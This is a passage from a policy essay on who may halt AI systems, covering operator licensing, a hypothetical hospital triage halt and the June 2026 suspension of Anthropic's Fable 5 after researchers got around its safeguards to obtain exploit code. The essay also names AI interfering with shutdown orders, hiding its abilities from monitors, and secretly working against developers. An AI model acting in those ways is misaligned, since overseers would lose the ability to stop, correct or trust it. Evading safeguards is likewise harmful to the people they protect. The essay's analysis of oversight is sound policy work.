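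Two other proposals would approve what the AI does without calling it a provider. The American Medical Association says the authorization it wants for clinical AI would not be a license to practice medicine. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, a researcher named Bergman proposes a federal office that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard and charge developers for the certification. A national office could afford better tests than fifty state boards, though it would know less about how each hospital uses the software.

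### Cheaper ways to check people

| Arrangement | What it checks | What the authority can take away | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **License for engineers** | Training, competence and conduct | The right to build commercial AI | Who watches the system in use |
| **License for AI operators** | Skill at supervising a system | The right to supervise | Whether the system works |
| **Voluntary certification** | Competence, if the person applies | The certificate | Whether employers care about it |
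| **Registration** | Who does the job, and perhaps their training | A place on the register | Skill, if there is no test |
| **License for the firm** | Procedures, staffing and controls | Permission to operate | Which employee may stop the system |
| **Approval of the AI system** | Performance against a standard | Permission to use the system | Sudden failures between tests |

Licensing the firm handles updates better than licensing people does. Under New York's bill, a company would need the state's consent before changing how its system makes decisions, and the state would normally have 30 business days to object. An individual's license can't provide that check. The delay might be tolerable for triage software, but it would be a serious problem if the change was meant to fix a dangerous fault. To address this, the bill exempts minor updates and error corrections, but that leaves room for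 companies and the state to disagree about which updates are minor.

Voluntary certification is the easiest to keep current, because no legislature has to approve a new syllabus. It also lets competent people work without a certificate. Few people took the software engineering exam, which suggests that few will seek certification if employers don't ask for it. Hospitals and insurers could change that by requiring a certificate in their contracts, and they could drop the requirement if certified overseers turned out to be no better than others.

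Registration is probably the best first step for AI operators. A hospital would send the regulator the names of the people who supervise its triage system, with proof that each had practiced halting it. If one hospital found a fault, the regulator could warn the overseers at all the others within the hour. It could also ask them, without their managers present, whether they had ever wanted to stop the system and what happened if they tried. If the answers showed that trained people caught failures that untrained people missed, the case for an exam would be much stronger. An exam would waste their time if most of them had noticed the failures but hadn't dared to act.

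## How can an operator's power be joined to a licensing body and a regulator?

An operator can halt a dangerous system within minutes but usually only at her own site, while a regulator can halt every copy but may need weeks to gather evidence. It is probably best to let the operator stop a system on her own authority for a few hours and have other people decide when it restarts. The regulator would step in when a fault affects many sites, and a licensing body would judge whether the operator had acted reasonably. Most of these arrangements have precedents, though several went badly. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash, and in June 2026 it forced two AI models offline without a published standard for bringing them back.

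### Four arrangements

The hospital could give the nurse who supervises its triage system anything from a right to advise to full authority to stop the system. The arrangements differ mainly in who bears the loss when a halt comes too late or turns out to be a mistake.

| Arrangement | Who pays for delay | Who pays for a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator advises, management decides** | Patients, while the nurse looks for a manager | The hospital and its patients, though managers will seldom order one |
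| **Operator stops alone, with a review afterward** | Almost nobody, if she notices in time | The hospital and its patients, and the nurse if she lacks protection |
| **Two people must agree** | Patients, until the second person arrives | The hospital and its patients, but less often |
| **Only the regulator can order a halt** | Patients at every site with the fault | The provider and all its customers at once |

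Leaving the decision to management is good enough when harm builds up slowly, but it works poorly in an emergency, such as when a man has chest pain at two in the morning. Swedish safety representatives already have something close to the second arrangement, with an inspector who settles disputes.

The effect of requiring two people to agree depends on whether they must agree to run a system or to stop it. An airliner can't leave unless the captain and the dispatcher both approve, so either can stop it. But if the nurse and a physician must both agree to turn off the ranking, either can keep it on. Suppose the nurse and physician each recognize 90 percent of dangerous shifts and wrongly see danger on 5 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can stop the system, they will stop it on 99 percent of dangerous shifts and almost 10 percent of safe ones. If both must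 agree to stop it, they will do so on only 81 percent of dangerous shifts and 0.25 percent of safe ones.

With the figures assumed in the earlier example, letting either the nurse or the physician stop the system yields almost no net gain, while requiring both to agree yields about twice the net gain of letting the nurse act alone. This assumes a physician is available immediately. If finding one takes so long that half the harm has already happened, letting the nurse act alone yields more.

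The hospital can get much of both benefits by letting the nurse stop the system at once and having a physician check soon afterward. Patients then don't have to wait for the second opinion, and a false alarm might lead to half an hour of ranking by hand instead of a whole night.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

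An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The crew had a stop control, switches that cut power to the motor pushing the nose down. They used it, as the FAA's instructions advised, but couldn't regain control of the plane. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on March 13, after satellite data showed that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths. A captain could have refused to fly a MAX, but she could not have compared two crashes on different continents or grounded anyone else's aircraft.

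The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. FAA pilots tested the new version in flight, and pilots from several countries tried out the training. When the FAA lifted its order in November 2020, it required airlines to install the software, separate some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before it carried any. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA also decided for itself whether each newly built MAX was airworthy, a job it had previously let Boeing do. Other regulators made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

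This is a good model for restarting an AI system with a fault in every copy. The provider would have to repair the fault and show that the new version handled the cases that had gone wrong, and each hospital would run it on dummy patients before using it on real ones. It is a less encouraging model for deciding when to stop, because the people on the Ethiopian flight died after the FAA delayed grounding the plane. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion, which helps explain why a regulator might hesitate.

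### The June 2026 suspension

The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 came much faster, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two were versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, while a few trusted cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

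The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and wouldn't describe the threat. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models.

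The government argued that the bypass gave people access to dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had not taken it seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

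In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company complied with the directive, but argued that recalling a model over such a finding would essentially stop all new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. This supports its view that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. As Perez notes, the government never published the order, so outsiders can't tell what else officials knew.

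Getting the models back took 19 days. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the company's first changes were found inadequate by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often. On June 26, the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

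Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can have a gap, but a written standard for the restart would have made clear what the company still had to prove.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticizes the government for acting ad hoc, without a binding framework that companies and allies could follow. The company doesn't oppose the power itself. Two days before the order, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. He wanted to limit that power to four kinds of risk, including hacking and biological weapons, and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

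The disruption hurt customers whichever side was right. If a hospital outside the United States had been running its triage on Fable 5, the nurse would have lost the ranking without warning, for a reason unrelated to her patients. Her plan for working without the system therefore has to cover a regulator's stop as well as her own.

### The objection to broad stops

A regulator's order can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In May 2010, about five weeks after the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. It halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued with other companies, and on June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium.

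Feldman held that the department hadn't justified its decision because it hadn't explained why a failure on one rig meant all the others were dangerous, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet. Its report also gave the false impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. The costs of the halt fell on rig crews, suppliers and coastal towns with no connection to the blowout.

The department had a reasonable case. The well was still leaking, nobody yet knew exactly why it had blown out, and a second blowout would have needed ships and crews that were already busy with the first. In July, in response to the lawsuit, the department issued a new moratorium with a better explanation. This one was defined by the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, but it covered most of the same rigs. The department lifted it in October, ahead of schedule.

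This objection is weaker when an order covers copies of one AI model, because any fault in one copy is in all of them, which isn't true of 33 separate wells. It would apply fully to an order that halted every company's models because one had failed. The June order raises a different problem. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, the order cut off hundreds of millions of users without removing the danger.

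### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the government explicit power to order a halt. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

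A covered incident can be any of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal nobody intended

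The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to check that the company had complied.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to decide, and if it didn't answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

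The bill sets no deadline for the court, no end date for the order, and no standard for restarting the system. A company could win back its customers only by persuading the department or a judge, without knowing what evidence would be enough. Congress could fix this fairly easily by making each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the department published its reasons and its conditions for a restart.

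The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill probably wouldn't cover the June suspension either, since a user getting around safeguards isn't one of the four incidents.

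The hospital almost certainly wouldn't have to comply with the act. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), the lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads it as aimed at model developers and the first companies to build on their models, and notes that it leaves the decision to use the switch to the government. The act would give the nurse no authority, although her hospital might get a warning when an order affected its system. Under the bill, the department would also consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, which could matter more to the nurse than the shutdown itself.

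Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. By early October it had gained more cosponsors from both parties, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

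### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies hold much of the evidence a regulator needs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed placing independent evaluators inside these companies. It also called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the day it was published.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is more restricted than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

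The announced terms cover access and publication but give the evaluators no power to stop anything. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a training run looked dangerous, Apollo might have trouble even making that public, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

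Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that payment not depend on what they find. Those conditions would make an evaluator's warning more credible, but the company could still ignore it.

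It might be better to let evaluators take an urgent concern directly to a regulator, without the company's permission, than to give them their own stop authority. The regulator would have the power to order a short pause. Evaluators would supply the evidence, and a public official would be accountable for the order. The case for giving evaluators stop authority is that they would be more independent than employees and know more than a regulator. But an evaluator that had decided not to halt a training run would later be judging a decision it shared.

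### Who would run the licensing body

A licensing body for AI operators could be part of the regulator, as it is at the NRC and the FAA. It could also be a private organization under government supervision, like FINRA, or a board of practitioners, like those that license many professions in American states. Practitioners know the work best, but they have an interest in keeping competitors out.

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners shows how this can go wrong. Six of its eight members were practicing dentists, elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth whitening in malls and salons, the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop. The Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case, and the board argued that, as a state agency, it was immune from federal antitrust law.

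In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only when it acts under a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not work in the market the board regulates. The power to supervise isn't enough if nobody uses it. The dissenters objected that the Court hadn't explained how many practitioners it takes to control a board.

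Under the decision, a state could still let AI operators run their own board if an official with a veto reviewed rules that restricted competition, such as one allowing only registered nurses to supervise triage software. The state could also give control of the board to people who aren't operators. The ruling covers state boards, so a federal licensing agency would face different rules.

Antitrust law also protects competition rather than patients, so it would do little about a board that quietly discouraged operators from stopping profitable systems. To guard against that, the board should include patients' representatives and people who have supervised such systems, but nobody who currently works for a provider or a hospital that uses one. A separate body should hear appeals. If the licensing body needs fees, it could charge hospitals a flat amount per system, so that it wouldn't earn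 more by requiring more licenses.

### One night in the emergency department

In this hypothetical example, the nurse is licensed and can act alone to stop the ranking, subject to a review afterward. The deadlines are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to test them.

| Time | What happens | Illustrative deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **2:10 a.m.** | The nurse finds her third serious mistake within an hour, which meets the hospital's written trigger. The physician on duty is busy with a trauma patient. | None |
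| **2:14 a.m.** | She asks a colleague to take over the system's recheck reminders, then halts it. | Immediately |
| **2:40 a.m.** | She and another nurse finish ranking all 26 waiting patients by hand. | 30 minutes after the stop |
| **2:45 a.m.** | She phones the on-call manager, technician and provider, and puts a notice on the screen. | 1 hour |
| **2:55 a.m.** | The physician looks at the three cases and agrees that two were dangerous. | 1 hour |
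| **3:10 a.m.** | The technician saves the rankings, the patient data behind them, the software version and a record of who did what. | 1 hour, and before any repair |
| **5:40 a.m.** | The provider traces the fault to an update from the previous evening and warns the other hospitals that installed it. | 4 hours |
| **8:30 a.m.** | A second physician and a technician, who report to different managers, decide to restore the previous version. | Start of the day shift |
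| **9:15 a.m.** | The old version ranks 20 past cases correctly and goes back into use. | None |
| **11:00 a.m.** | The regulator suspends the faulty update at every hospital. | 24 hours after the report |
| **Day 30** | The licensing body closes its review without action against the nurse. | 30 days |

Since the update, the system had treated a missing blood pressure reading as normal. The man with chest pain had no reading because the cuff had failed, so the system had ranked him below a patient with a sprained wrist. The nurse couldn't have known this at 2:14, and the trigger didn't require her to.

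If the physician on duty had found nothing wrong at 2:55, she and the on-call technician could have agreed to restart the system. Neither should be able to restart it alone, and the on-call manager shouldn't be able to at all. If the physician and technician disagree, the system should stay off until the regulator's duty officer decides. The hospital would need enough staff to rank patients by hand until then.

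The hospital can decide to restart with the old version because it only needs to know whether that version works there. The faulty update affects many hospitals, so the regulator should decide when it can be used again. The provider would have to show that it had fixed the fault and checked how the system handled other missing readings. In either case, the hospital must tell the provider and the regulator, much as the EU's suspension duties will require.

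The licensing body's review should be short. The nurse submits a page explaining what she saw, and the reviewers ask whether a competent operator with the same information could reasonably have stopped the system. Suppose the ranking was right because the man with chest pain had already had a normal heart test, which she hadn't noticed. Her mistake would have lost the hospital an hour. The reviewers might recommend better training or a clearer screen, but she would keep her license with no mark on it. She is also more likely to stop the system the next time if operators get little blame for honest false alarms.

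Her license would be at risk if she had invented the mistakes, or stopped the ranking and left the patients unranked. It should also be at risk if she had seen three serious errors, enough to meet the trigger, and done nothing. The licensing body will hear about such a case only if the hospital also reports nights when the trigger was met and the system stayed on.

### Where this could fail

Reviewing every halt could easily overwhelm the regulator. In the earlier example, nurses halted the system on about 5 percent of shifts. If 1,000 hospitals each ran two shifts a day, there would be roughly 100 halts daily. At five hours per halt, the regulator would need more than 60 inspectors each day just to triage them. With the error rates assumed above, a physician's quick check would leave about seven halts a day in force, which four or five inspectors could handle. The regulator would need even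 fewer if it investigated only disputes and faults that appeared at several sites.

It would also need people who understand the models. The think tank IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI but warns against creating regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse. The June suspension offers some support for both concerns. CAISI had the expertise to test a repair within days, but companies had no published rule they could hold the government to.

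A captured licensing body would be harder to notice than a slow regulator, because the damage would consist of operators not stopping systems they should have stopped. Suppose the body closed every complaint against operators who had left a failing system on, and opened long investigations into those who had halted one. Nurses would learn within a year or two that leaving the system on was safer for them. If the body published each decision without names, along with the number of cases of each kind, outsiders could spot the pattern.

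The hospital could also use the nurse's license to shift blame. Suppose it had cut the night staff, skipped her drills for a year, and installed the update without testing it. If a patient died before she noticed the fault, the hospital could say that a licensed overseer had been in charge. The licensing body has no power over the hospital, so she could be the only person it can punish. Before taking away her license, it should therefore have to wait for the regulator to establish what the hospital gave her to work with, including whether her stop control worked and whether anyone was free to help her rank 26 patients by hand.
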